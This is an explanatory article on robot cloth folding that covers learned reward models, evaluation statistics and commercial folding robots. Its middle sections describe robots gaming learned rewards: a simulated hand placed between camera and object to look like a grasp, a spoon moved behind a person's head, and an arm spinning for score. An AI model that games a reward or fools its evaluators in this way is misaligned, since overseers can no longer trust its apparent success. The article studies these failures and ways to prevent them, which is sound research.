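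Across five tasks, some with deformable objects, the final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of 120 trials per task, on two robots that hadn't contributed any data. In packaging phones, practice with 96 robots cut the failures from 25 in 120 to 2. The initial policy still learned from human demonstrations and corrections, so practice reduces human work only once the robot is fairly competent. The search can also miss the mistake that caused a failure, a problem RECAP's value function is meant to avoid. If a double grip ruins a fold a minute later, the last three seconds show the ruined fold, and the program will look for good examples of folding when the robot needed examples of grasping.

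A robot can also correct some mistakes without practice. *FoldBack* (Zhuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that plans a whole fold in advance and checks each grasp as it happens. If the gripper misses the cloth or loses it, the robot returns to its position before the grasp, chooses a different spot and revises the rest of the plan. This requires no recovery demonstrations or retraining. On 33 real garments, it folded successfully in 75.2% of attempts, compared with 45.7% for the best earlier method. But the policy doesn't change between attempts, so the robot doesn't learn to avoid mistakes it makes repeatedly.

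RECAP still needs people to label outcomes, make corrections and put the laundry back in the basket, which Amin and colleagues list as limitations. They also note that the robot learns in batches rather than while it works, and that they chose the 201 bins, the advantage threshold and the rule for marking corrections because these worked, without systematically testing alternatives.

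## How do learned rewards go wrong when a robot optimises them?

Physical Intelligence's laundry robot improved because its learned reward model scored most of its movements correctly. But a robot's movements change with practice, and a model that scored the old ones accurately can score the new ones wrongly. **Reward hacking** means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted, as the simulated arm did when it flipped a brick to satisfy a hand-written reward. Loopholes in a learned reward are harder to find because there is no written rule to check.

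### Why practice finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose a reward model scores folds from 0 to 1, and its errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a robot makes 100 equally good folds and engineers keep the one with the highest score, that score will be about 0.25 too high on average, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed. Policy training repeatedly selects for high scores in the same way, and it can also take the robot into situations where the model's errors are much larger.

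A judge that only accepts or rejects attempts has the same problem. Suppose a robot that is new to folding succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the judge accepts 95% of successes and 2% of failures. On average, 1,000 attempts look like this:

| | Attempts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 50 | 47.5 |
| Failures | 950 | 19 |

The judge classifies about 98% of the attempts correctly, but 19 of the 66.5 it accepts (29%) are failures. Failures are so common at this stage that wrongly accepting even a small share of them adds many failures to the accepted attempts.

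The effect of training on the accepted attempts depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes. Suppose the robot copies real folds and accepted failures in these proportions, and completes a real fold half the time when it copies one. If the judge's mistakes are random, caused by a passing shadow for example, each new failure still has only a 2% chance of being accepted, and the share of failures among accepted attempts drops to about 4%.

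But suppose all 19 accepted failures are of one kind, in which a flat top layer hides a wad of cloth, and the judge always accepts these and no others. A hidden wad is also easier to produce than a real fold, so the robot manages it nine times in ten when it copies one. Repeating the training gives these results:

| Round of training | Attempts that really succeed | Attempts the judge accepts | Failures among accepted attempts |
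|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| First | 36% | 60% | 43% |
| Second | 28% | 66% | 59% |
| Third | 21% | 73% | 73% |

An engineer who watched only the acceptance rate would see steady progress, although the robot gets worse after the first round. The judge hasn't changed, but it accepts about two-thirds of failures by the end, up from 2% at the start, because most failures are now of the kind it can't recognise.

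### The hand in front of the camera

In the best-known case of a learned reward going wrong when a robot optimises it, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects. It learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the human judges to be grasping it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes this case in its account of the comparison method that Christiano and colleagues developed at OpenAI and DeepMind.

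A flat image from one viewpoint gives few clues about depth, so a hand in front of an object can look just like a hand around it. The judges may also have had little time to look closely. In the main experiments with this method, Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one or two seconds, and they took three to five seconds to answer. Judges preferred movements that looked like grasps, so training made those movements more common. The robot didn't need any idea of a camera or a judge for this to happen, though OpenAI describes such policies as tricking the evaluators.

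The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They didn't need to change the learning algorithm, because the reward model had correctly learned what the judges preferred. More comparisons from the same viewpoint would only have confirmed the mistake.

A reward model can also generalise wrongly from human judgements that are all correct. Engineers can distinguish this from errors in the judgements by showing a suspicious, high-scoring attempt to the original judge. If the judge rejects it, the reward model scored it wrongly. If the judge approves it but someone standing beside the robot can see that the grasp is empty, the judge could not see enough to tell.

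### Accurate predictions from the wrong feature

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied reward models trained on correct labels. A program chose between simulated robots' attempts according to a known true reward. In the largest experiments, each reward model learned from 52,326 of these comparisons. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

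| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | The arm folds up and spins |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | The spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | The end of the arm circles near the itch |

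These policies scored higher on the learned rewards than the policies trained on the true reward did, so reinforcement learning had successfully optimised the learned rewards. It had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly rated as excellent.

The feeding robot shows how this happens. In nearly all the training attempts, the spoon approached from in front of the face. Suppose d is the spoon's distance from the mouth, counted as positive in front of it and negative behind. Two possible rewards are:

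| Spoon's position | d | Reward −\|d\| | Reward −d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | −20 | 20 |

The two rewards rank positions in front of the face the same way, so comparisons between attempts that stay there can't show which is right. The model learned something like −d, which makes the back of the head the best place for the spoon. The spinning arm had a similar cause. In the training data, faster joint movement went with slightly higher rewards, so the robot got a very high score by spinning very fast.

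Testing a reward model on more attempts of the same kind can't reveal these errors. Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. They also measured how far two reward models of different sizes were from the true reward, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. The larger model was slightly closer on the training data (0.21 against 0.23) but further away in the situations that the trained policies reached (0.71 against 0.60).

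Missing information hurt performance even more. When the reward model for feeding couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A robot with the same limited observations could feed people 99% of the time if it trained on the true reward. So a towel robot might fold well without sensing hidden layers of cloth, but a reward model probably needs to sense those layers if it learns from people who care about them.

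These results show that learned rewards can go wrong, but they are less useful for predicting whether they will in practice. All the tasks were simulated, and nobody added comparisons of new attempts as the policies improved. On another task, running with a simple two-legged robot, the reward model was roughly right once it had enough data.

### Giving a reason for the choice

A comparison shows which attempt someone preferred but not why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) added a short reason to each answer. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, one red and one blue. In each training task, the larger cube always had the same colour, so a model could predict every choice from colour alone. The researchers then swapped the colours and tested the model again.

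The method turns each attempt into a list of numbers, φ, and the written reason into another, ψ. It then splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Each part contributes to the attempt's score. Training makes the first part predict the person's choice. In the stricter of two versions, it also pushes the rest to score both attempts equally. This makes it harder for the model to attribute the choice to colour when the reason is "the cube is larger".

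With camera images as input, the models ranked this share of picking attempts correctly after the colours changed:

| Training | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | 17% | 71% |
| Four tasks | 53% | 96% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the model that scored 17% had mostly learned to follow colour. Adding tasks helped even without reasons, because the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others. Reasons also helped when scarce. In a version that used the simulator's measurements instead of images, accuracy was 82% with a reason for every answer, 78% with a reason for a quarter of the answers, and 60% with none.

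However, a program generated both the choices and the reasons, and the reasons were always relevant. People's explanations may be less reliable. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study never mentioned the position of the clothes, which had influenced their choice. If annotators prefer a towel for its colour but say it looks neater, this method would push the reward model to attribute their preference to neatness.

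### Visual judges on real robots

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), a different group from Tien's, tested three visual reward models on human-scored videos of real robots. The models were ReWiND, GVL running on GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model further trained to score robots. For each pair of attempts, the researchers checked whether the model and the person preferred the same one.

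| Task | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 72–77% |
| Turning objects or pouring | Low to mid 60s |
| Using tools | 52–62% |

Guessing would again get 50%. The models often gave high scores to attempts that people disliked. In one video, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores. In another, nuts spilled beside a plate while GVL's and ReWiND's scores kept rising. Some of the disagreement between the models and people may come from the test, which added up the scores over each video and so could favour longer attempts.

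Tian and colleagues argue that missing senses such as touch can't fully explain the errors, because people judged the same attempts well without those senses. The model, rather than the camera view, therefore seems to cause most of these errors, although evaluators who ran the robots may have seen more than the cameras recorded.

These tests misled the models, but no robot trained on their scores, so none could exploit them. The nearest thing to a recent real-world case of exploitation is in *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the Yang and colleagues who built the T-shirt robot). A robot practised passing a container from one hand to the other. After 90 attempts with Robometer's progress scores as the reward, it succeeded in 5 of 30 tests, compared with 14 of 30 when it was rewarded only for success. The researchers blame unreliable progress estimates, but they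 don't describe what the robot learned to do instead, so it may have learned little rather than found a loophole.

An earlier case is clearer. When Singh and colleagues trained their real robot's classifier only once, in advance, the robot never succeeded in tests. Published results may also understate the problem, because researchers who notice a robot exploiting its reward will probably fix the reward and report only the later runs.

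### What each remedy can fix

Remedies differ in whether they can correct the model, the judge's view, or both.

| Remedy | Corrects the model? | Corrects a misleading view? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label new attempts during training | Yes | No | People's time |
| Made-up failures | Partly | No | They may not resemble real failures |
| Real failures | Yes | Only with labels from a better view | Robot time and possible damage |
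| Extra cameras or depth cues | Only if information was missing | Yes | Equipment and computation |
| Several reward models | If they make different mistakes | No | More training |
| Ignoring uncertain scores | For unfamiliar scenes | No | Useful new movements may earn nothing |
| Separate scores for each criterion | Partly | No | More questions per attempt |

Collecting new labels during training has the best record of preventing these failures. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting human comparisons throughout training stopped policies from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. The comparisons took people between 30 minutes and five hours per experiment. Singh and colleagues' robot also benefited when people checked a few dozen images that its reward model had scored highly.

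The chance of catching a flawed reward depends on which attempts people check. In the towel example, ten accepted attempts have a 97% chance of including a hidden wad, compared with only 17% for ten random attempts from before training. Checking accepted attempts only helps if the person looks under the top layer.

**Made-up failures** are easy to produce. Lee and colleagues generated 54,135 examples without running a robot, and their smaller model was much less accurate when trained without them. But a video of a success cut short doesn't look like a video of a robot that has gripped two layers of cloth and carried on. ReWiND also learns from altered successes, and it still scored bad attempts too highly in the tests on real videos.

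**Real failures** seem to work better. Tian and colleagues added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions alone hardly helped. Adding videos of the failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks, but not on tool use. For tool use, GVL also needed an example of how the score should change at each moment. To get one, the researchers had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that agreed with the person's preference. Adding these scores to the prompt raised accuracy by about 10%, even for tool use and pouring. The examples came from the same tasks as the tests, so a new task would probably need its own.

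An extra camera at the side would have shown the gap between the simulated hand and its object. But the fix in 2017 was the white lines, so that case supports better views in general more than extra cameras. No camera will show a crease inside a finished fold, so somebody would have to unfold some of the towels to check.

An **ensemble**, or group of reward models, gives some protection if its members make different mistakes. If three models each accept 2% of failures independently, all three will accept only about one failure in 125,000, while still accepting 86% of successes. But models that learn from the same images often share mistakes. If all three miss the hidden wad, requiring them to agree doesn't help. Christiano and colleagues found in early experiments that averaging the scores of several models helped, but choosing questions by how much the models disagreed made performance worse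 on some tasks.

Scoring each criterion separately can stop a high score for speed from hiding a low one for hygiene. Torne and colleagues found that their robots did better with separate scores, but they didn't test whether separate scores prevent reward hacking.

### Ignoring scores the model isn't sure of

RARM (Reference-Anchored Reward Model) gives no reward when its estimate of the robot's progress is too uncertain. It needs one recording of a successful attempt, which it divides into short, overlapping clips. As the robot practises, RARM compares the robot's latest movements with every clip to find the best match. If that clip comes halfway through the recording, RARM estimates that the robot is about halfway through the task.

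The system then checks whether the match is good enough. Some clips attract higher scores than others, so Yang and colleagues compare the recording with itself to find the best score that each clip j can get, mⱼ, and set the threshold at

$$\delta_j = m_j - 0.5$$

For example, if a clip's best score is 4.0, a match of 3.8 counts as confident but one of 2.9 doesn't. The robot gets a reward of 1 only when a confident match puts it further along than before, so it gets no reward for repeating the same fold.

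The researchers tested this on a real two-armed robot. In each case, a small network learned to steer an existing policy without changing it. After 90 practice attempts, the numbers of successes in 30 tests were:

| Task | Before practice | Reward for success only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Passing a container between hands | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
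| Folding a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

The folding result is far too large to be explained by chance variation between test attempts, but Yang and colleagues give only one figure per method and don't show how much it would vary if they repeated the training. The improvement also took time, and after 30 practice attempts both RARM and Robometer had succeeded in only 4 of 30 tests. The shirt started flat, and a fold counted if the robot completed three stages in order and the shirt ended up within a marked area, so the test didn't measure neatness. An operator still recorded success or failure after every practice attempt.

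Performance got worse when the researchers stopped ignoring uncertain matches, but they tested this only in two simulated tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from that step. They also compared one successful and one failed recording of real folding. The failure earned half as much reward as the success when uncertain matches were ignored, but nearly twice as much as the success when they weren't.

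The check can't catch a failure that looks like success. If the simulated hand's false grasp looked the same on camera as a real one, RARM would match it with high confidence. The threshold also comes from a single successful recording, and Tian and colleagues argue that it is extremely hard to control how often a model accepts failures if it is trained only on successes. A robot that found a better way to fold might also earn nothing, because its movements wouldn't match the recording.

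### Has the problem stayed small in practice?

Most of the cloth-folding robots that practised with learned scores got better at folding, according to the people who tested them. Reward hacking is arguably a problem mainly in simulators, where a policy can train for a million steps against a fixed reward. By contrast, Physical Intelligence's robots practised for only a few rounds, stayed close to a reference policy, and had a person label each attempt.

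The towel arithmetic partly supports this. With the same judge, failures make up 29% of accepted attempts when the robot succeeds 5% of the time, 2% when it succeeds 50% of the time, and 0.2% when it succeeds 90% of the time. Starting from a policy that has already learned from demonstrations therefore removes much of the danger.

Even when practice is limited, a bad reward can waste most of it. The robot that passed a container between its hands had only 90 attempts and couldn't change its underlying policy, yet it did worse with Robometer's scores than with a simple reward for success. It still did slightly better than before practice, so the limits may have prevented a collapse.

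Human labels aren't perfect either. If a robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and a person accepts every success and 1% of the failures, then 16% of the accepted attempts are failures. Tien and colleagues found that policies could get much worse when about 3% of the comparisons used to train the reward models were wrong, even though the models still did well on test data.

So the counter-argument is reasonable for a robot that already folds well and has people checking its work. It is much weaker when a company wants to replace those people with a learned judge. It is also weaker when a laundry introduces a new garment, because the robot's success rate falls again, and the judge's mistakes do the most damage when that rate is low.

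## What does a high success rate in a test show?

Most of the results so far have been success rates, such as 25 folded shirts in 30 attempts. To count the successes, a tester needs a rule for what makes a shirt folded, and programmers found that rule very hard to write as a reward. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports that many papers never state their rule for success. Three of these researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate over the table with the cup, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the attempt a failure and the third called it a success.

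### One sloppy fold, several verdicts

Suppose a robot folds a T-shirt that starts flat on a table. It makes the folds in the right order but misses one grasp and has to try again. The shirt ends up in the right place with a crease across the chest, and the job takes 70 seconds.

Published tests would disagree about this shirt. In Yang and colleagues' test of RARM, a fold counts only if the robot finishes three stages in order and the shirt ends up inside a target area, and an attempt lasts at most 50 seconds. Moletta and colleagues award marks for each correct pick and placement, and in one analysis they counted 0.75 of the marks as a success. Physical Intelligence relies on people's verdicts, with a limit of 200 seconds for a T-shirt that starts in a basket. Kadi and Terzić (2025), in *LaGarNet*, measure how well a robot has flattened a garment by comparing its outline with a goal outline,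 and a tester could do the same for folds:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area inside both outlines}}{\text{area inside at least one outline}}$$

| Rule | Verdict on the sloppy fold |
|---|---|
| Stages in order, shirt inside the target area | Success |
| The same, within 50 seconds | Failure |
| At least 0.75 of the marks for picks and placements | Success, with full marks |
| Overlap with a goal outline | A high score, because a crease barely changes the outline |
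| A person's verdict, within 200 seconds | Depends on whether the instructions mention creases |

If a robot folded half its shirts this way and the other half quickly and perfectly, its success rate would be 100% under the first rule and 50% under the second. The rules can also be too strict. Even if the owner wouldn't care where a well-folded shirt lies, the first rule counts it as a failure when it is just outside the target area.

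A time limit can change the result of a comparison. Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) compares robots' results in simulation and in reality. The robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality, although the researchers had expected simulation to be easier. The simulator stopped every attempt at a fixed time, whereas a person decided when to stop the real robot. When the researchers applied the simulator's limit to the real recordings, the real success rate was about as low as in simulation.

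Success rates also don't measure how smoothly a robot moves, which matters for picking up a cup. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe two successful attempts at pushing a bowl. In one, the robot touched the bowl almost at once and finished in 4 seconds. In the other, it first moved back and forth in the air above the bowl and took 15 seconds. They recommend also reporting a smoothness score calculated from the hand's speed. The first attempt scored −2.7 and the second −11.1, where closer to zero is smoother.

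Detailed rules make scoring fairly consistent. Toyota's testers answered yes-or-no questions about each attempt, and other people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 attempts. The two groups disagreed about success in 2.3% of the rechecked attempts. That disagreement rate is small for comparing two robots that each succeed about half the time, but it is more than twice the failure rate of a robot that succeeds 99% of the time. Measuring such a robot requires carefully checking every failure and many of the successes.

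### What twenty successes in a row prove

Suppose a robot folds 20 towels without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, by setting this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

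| Attempts, all successful | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A robot with a perfect score in 20 attempts might still fail on one towel in seven. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At 2.4 minutes per garment, roughly the pace of Physical Intelligence's robot in an unfamiliar home, that would take 120 hours of continuous folding. If one attempt fails, the tester needs about 4,700 attempts in total to support the same claim.

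Comparing two methods is also difficult. Suppose one succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts and the other in 12 of 20. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about 30% of the time.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues prefer to calculate the probability that the policy with the lower success rate is actually better. They treat every success rate as equally plausible before the test and update on the results. For two policies that served pancakes in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 attempts, they estimate an 11% probability that the second is better. The same calculation gives about 9% when one method succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts and another in 12 of 20. That favours the first method but doesn't establish that it is better. With the same percentages and ten times as many attempts, there would be hardly any doubt, which is why they ask researchers to report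 the number of attempts as well as the percentage.

If two methods have true success rates of 80% and 60%, a tester needs about 80 attempts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Few of the folding experiments in earlier sections had that many.

### A load of fifty

For someone doing laundry, the chance of getting through a whole load may matter more than the success rate per garment. If a robot folds 99.1% of garments successfully and failures are independent, the chance of a faultless load of 50 is

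$$0.991^{50} \approx 0.64$$

So about one load in three would contain at least one failure.

But failures usually aren't independent, because many of their causes last for more than one garment. A worn gripper, a knocked camera or low evening sun can affect every shirt in a load, and a household's laundry may include six of the same slippery blouse. Suppose a robot succeeds with 99.9% of garments on nine days out of ten, and with only 92% on the tenth day, when the light is bad. Its average is still 99.1%, but the results for whole loads are quite different:

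| | Faultless loads | Failures in a load on a bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 64% | No bad days |
| Failures concentrated on bad days | 86% | 4 on average |

The second robot finishes more loads without a failure, but on bad days it almost always needs help. A tester who visited on a good day would measure a 99.9% success rate and might never learn about the bad days.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues saw something similar in their own lab, where one of their shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with true success rates from about 41% to 85%. After someone reorganised the lab, the policy failed all eight new attempts from the same arrangements. If the reorganisation had made no difference, chance would produce a split this lopsided only about once in 500 times. The 41% to 85% range was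 a fair estimate for the lab as it had been, but it didn't apply after the reorganisation.

### What more attempts can't fix

A success rate depends on which attempts the tester chooses to run, so even thousands of attempts can give a misleading result. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements. One policy succeeded in 18 of 25 attempts and the other in 20. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements, so they must have succeeded in only 3 of 10 and 5 of 10 attempts from the other two. Had the researchers used only the three easy arrangements, they could have reported 100% for both policies, however many attempts they ran.

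The same is true of garments and lighting. A robot that has practised on one orange T-shirt may do very well with that shirt and badly with a black one.

Unreported retries can also raise a score. If a robot succeeds on 60% of tries, and a person puts the shirt back for up to two more tries after a failure, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Moletta and colleagues count recoveries that the robot makes by itself, which is reasonable because it could also recover that way in a home. But a robot saves its owner little work if the owner has to keep resetting the shirt.

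Choosing the best version of a policy can have a similar effect. Engineers often save copies of a policy, called checkpoints, during training. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70%, and they test each one 20 times. By luck, the best score will average about 17 out of 20, or 85%, so reporting it would overstate the success rate by about 15 percentage points. They can avoid this by testing the chosen checkpoint again on new attempts, or by choosing it without using the test results. For their preference-trained policies, Moletta and colleagues picked the checkpoint that best separated preferred from rejected demonstrations, so the folding results didn't influence the choice.

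Training also involves chance. If engineers train the same network twice on the same data, the two policies may differ in quality. Testing one of them thousands of times gives a precise success rate for that policy, but doesn't show how well the method would do if they trained the network again.

### Testing blind

People who have spent months on a new method may judge its attempts generously without meaning to. The Toyota researchers therefore ran blind tests, in which the person running the robot didn't know which policy was controlling it. They organised the attempts into small groups:

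1. The tester arranges the objects to match a reference picture, which the software lays over the live camera image.
2. The robot attempts the task with one of the policies, chosen at random.
3. The tester restores the arrangement, and the robot tries again with the next policy.
4. After every policy has had a turn, the tester moves on to a new arrangement.

A change in the light during the afternoon affects all the policies about equally. The researchers ran 50 real attempts for each combination of task, policy and test condition, 1,800 in total, and more than 47,000 attempts in simulation.

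One study tested whether it helps to train a policy on many tasks before specialising it in one. The first stage used about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. On average, the specialised policies did better than policies trained from scratch on a single task, and they needed only a fifth to a third as much data from that task to perform equally well.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* also warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, because their experiments are small and so are the real differences between methods. Even with 50 attempts per policy, if one policy succeeds half the time, another would have to succeed about 77% of the time for a standard test to detect the difference in four experiments out of five. Combining results from several tasks let the researchers draw firmer conclusions, but they acknowledge that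 they may have missed small effects. They also found that details such as how the software rescales its data often mattered more than changes to the learning method.

The researchers tried to make the tasks hard enough for a success rate of around 50%, because two policies that nearly always succeed are difficult to tell apart. They say they could easily have raised or lowered the rates by changing the difficulty, so a robot that scores 95% in one lab isn't necessarily better than one that scores 50% in another.

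Two policies with similar success rates may also fail in different ways. In another experiment by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a robot had to put an energy bar on a tray. One policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and the other in 14. The first usually failed because it couldn't grasp the bar or dropped it early. The second picked up the bar every time, but in six attempts it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. An owner might find one kind of failure much more acceptable than the other.

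### Letting other people choose the test

Letting other people choose the tests can stop developers from choosing convenient ones. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a network of testers at seven universities, all with the same type of robot arm. A central server picks two policies at random, and the tester doesn't know which they are. The tester arranges any scene, writes any instruction, and runs each policy once. The tester then gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, says which policy did better, and explains why.

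To turn these answers into a ranking, the researchers extended the Bradley–Terry model, which engineers also use to learn rewards from comparisons. The original model ignores differences between tasks, but a comparison is not very informative if both policies find the task trivial or impossible. The new model therefore gives each policy an ability θ and each type of task a difficulty τ. In a simplified form, the probability that policy A beats policy B is the chance that A manages the task and B doesn't:

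$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \tau)\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(\theta_B - \tau)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If A has an ability of 1 and B has an ability of 0, the results for two tasks are:

| Difficulty τ | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Same result for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 13% | 50% |
| 4 | 5% | 2% | 94% |

The policies' results seldom differ clearly on the harder task, so a close result there counts in the model as only weak evidence that they are equally good. The full version averages over several types of task and allows for a policy being unusually good or bad at each type. All the estimates come from the testers' preferences, and nobody has to label the tasks.

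Atreya and colleagues collected 612 comparisons of seven policies. They also built a reference ranking by running every policy on every task, which brought the total to 4,284 attempts. With the same number of attempts, the network's ranking was closer to this reference than a ranking from conventional tests in one place was. The reference used the tasks the testers had chosen, which may have favoured the network. Still, those tasks probably represent what people want from a robot better than a handful that one lab picked.

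A ranking doesn't show whether even the best policy is good enough to use, although the progress scores give some indication. The robots in the network also have only one arm, so they can't test the two-armed folding that most laundry robots do.

### Predicting results somewhere else

Simulators make large tests practical, but their results don't always carry over to real robots. Toyota's researchers ran three short tasks in both settings, and the real robot did better than the simulated one on two of them. One of the two involved a mug, and the time limit probably explains the difference there. The other was moving a kiwi fruit to the centre of a table. The policies behaved differently in simulation and in reality on that task, and the researchers haven't found out why.

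A policy can handle cloth better in simulation than on a real robot. Kadi and Terzić trained a policy in simulation to flatten four types of garment, using virtual clothes from a shared dataset. They then ran it on a real robot arm with a long-sleeved T-shirt, a dress, trousers and a skirt.

| Measure | Simulation, every garment type | Real garments, average |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered, compared with a fully flat garment | Above 94% | 87% |
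| Improvement from the starting state | Above 87% | 77% |
| Overlap with the goal outline | Above 79% | 79% |

The simulated figures are minimums and the real ones are averages, so the actual drop is probably larger than the one in the table. Two of the three measures show a clear loss, but a tester who looked only at the third, overlap, might conclude that the policy had transferred almost perfectly.

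In public contests, independent organisers set the same task for everyone. In the 2026 garment-folding contest described in *Learning to Fold*, the winner of the online round came second in the real-world final. This suggests that the online round was a reasonable guide, but one entrant's results can't show how well online rankings predict real-world ones in general.

Tests in familiar conditions can also hide differences between policies. In Toyota's simulator, the specialised policies were clearly better than those trained from scratch on only 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions. When the researchers changed the lighting, colours, textures and camera positions, success rates fell on most tasks, but the specialised policies were clearly better on 10 of 16. The changes didn't always make performance worse. One specialised policy, meant to turn a cup upside down, failed to leave its starting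 position in 89 of 200 attempts under normal conditions, but the researchers didn't see this problem with the changed lighting and colours.

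## What happens when folding robots leave the laboratory?

By 2026, several companies had put folding robots to work in laundries or homes, and three of them reported success rates above 99%. In each case, the company that built the robot also ran the test and decided what counted as a success.

### Towels and napkins

Gobano Robotics ran its two-armed robot for 18 hours in a French industrial laundry. Popular Science reports that the company claims a success rate of 99.5% and 68% of a human worker's throughput, which means a person could do the same work in about 12 hours. The robot handled only white towels, which it pulled from a heap. If it couldn't interpret a towel, it put it back to try again later, which Gobano says lets an employee do another job instead of standing at the controls. Popular Science mentions no outside check of the company's claims. It also doesn't define success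 or explain whether a towel returned to the heap counts as a failure.

Dyna Robotics, a Californian company, reported a longer run in 2025. Its robots took cloth napkins from a stack, folded each one four times and put it in a bin, as Pierce describes in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (2025). They folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, at 60% of human speed and with 99.4% success, or about five failures. The European's *Robot folds 800 napkins in 24 hours* gives a slightly lower count and attributes the figures to Dyna. At 850 napkins a day, each napkin took the robots about 100 seconds. If that is 60% of human speed, a person needs about a minute per napkin, which seems slow even for four folds. The comparison therefore depends a lot on whom Dyna timed and whether the time included breaks.

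Dyna's robots now run up to 16 hours a day in hotels, laundries and other businesses, according to heise online. Cents, a company that publishes advice for laundromat owners, says one of them is in a Sacramento laundromat. Cents also repeats the 99.4% figure but applies it to "napkins and linens", although Pierce describes a run with napkins only. The figure is unlikely to hold for linens such as bedsheets, which are much harder to fold than napkins.

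Industrial laundries also have a faster option for flat items. IFR's *Intelligent robots for commercial laundries* (2023) describes a robot from the Munich start-up Sewts that only loads towels and sheets into an ordinary folding machine. A Bavarian laundry has used it since November 2022. The robot handles 500 to 600 items an hour, compared with about 35 napkins an hour for Dyna's robots. Because the machine does the folding, the robot doesn't need to learn what a good fold is.

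### 778 folds in unfamiliar homes

Nobody makes a machine like that for a basket of mixed clothes. Sunday Robotics, a start-up in the San Francisco Bay Area, is trying to fold them with Memo, a two-armed home robot on a wheeled base, controlled by a model called ACT-2. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that Memo folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in homes it had never entered. The median fold took 2 minutes and 13 seconds and the average was 2.3 minutes, so a load of 50 garments would take nearly two hours.

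Sunday discloses much more about its test than Gobano or Dyna do about theirs. The test used nine types of garments, which started in piles or baskets. Sunday didn't train the robot on anything from the test homes, and it used the same model for every attempt. It fixed the grading rules beforehand, and a second annotator reviewed every grade.

An attempt was a success if the robot folded and stacked the garment without help. A separate quality rating started at five stars and lost one for each kind of flaw:

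- more than two inches (5 cm) of excess material folded inwards
- matching edges more than two inches apart
- a sleeve, leg or hood that sticks out by more than two inches
- a fold that hangs too far over the stack or comes apart on it

The stars make it possible to apply stricter rules to the same 785 attempts:

| What counts as a success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Folded and stacked without help | 778 | 99.1% |
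| The same, with at most one kind of flaw | 765 | 97.5% |
| The same, with no flaw | 574 | 73.1% |

A household that objects to any of these flaws would have to refold about one garment in four.

Sunday also proposes a general standard for such claims, called a **Solve**. A company that claims a Solve has to state how well the robot performs, which objects and places the claim covers (the scope), and how much extra data, training or human intervention each new place requires (the adaptation cost). Sunday's adaptation cost per home is zero, and its declared scope leaves out socks, bras and underwear. Large towels appear in a video clip but not among the nine garment types in the results.

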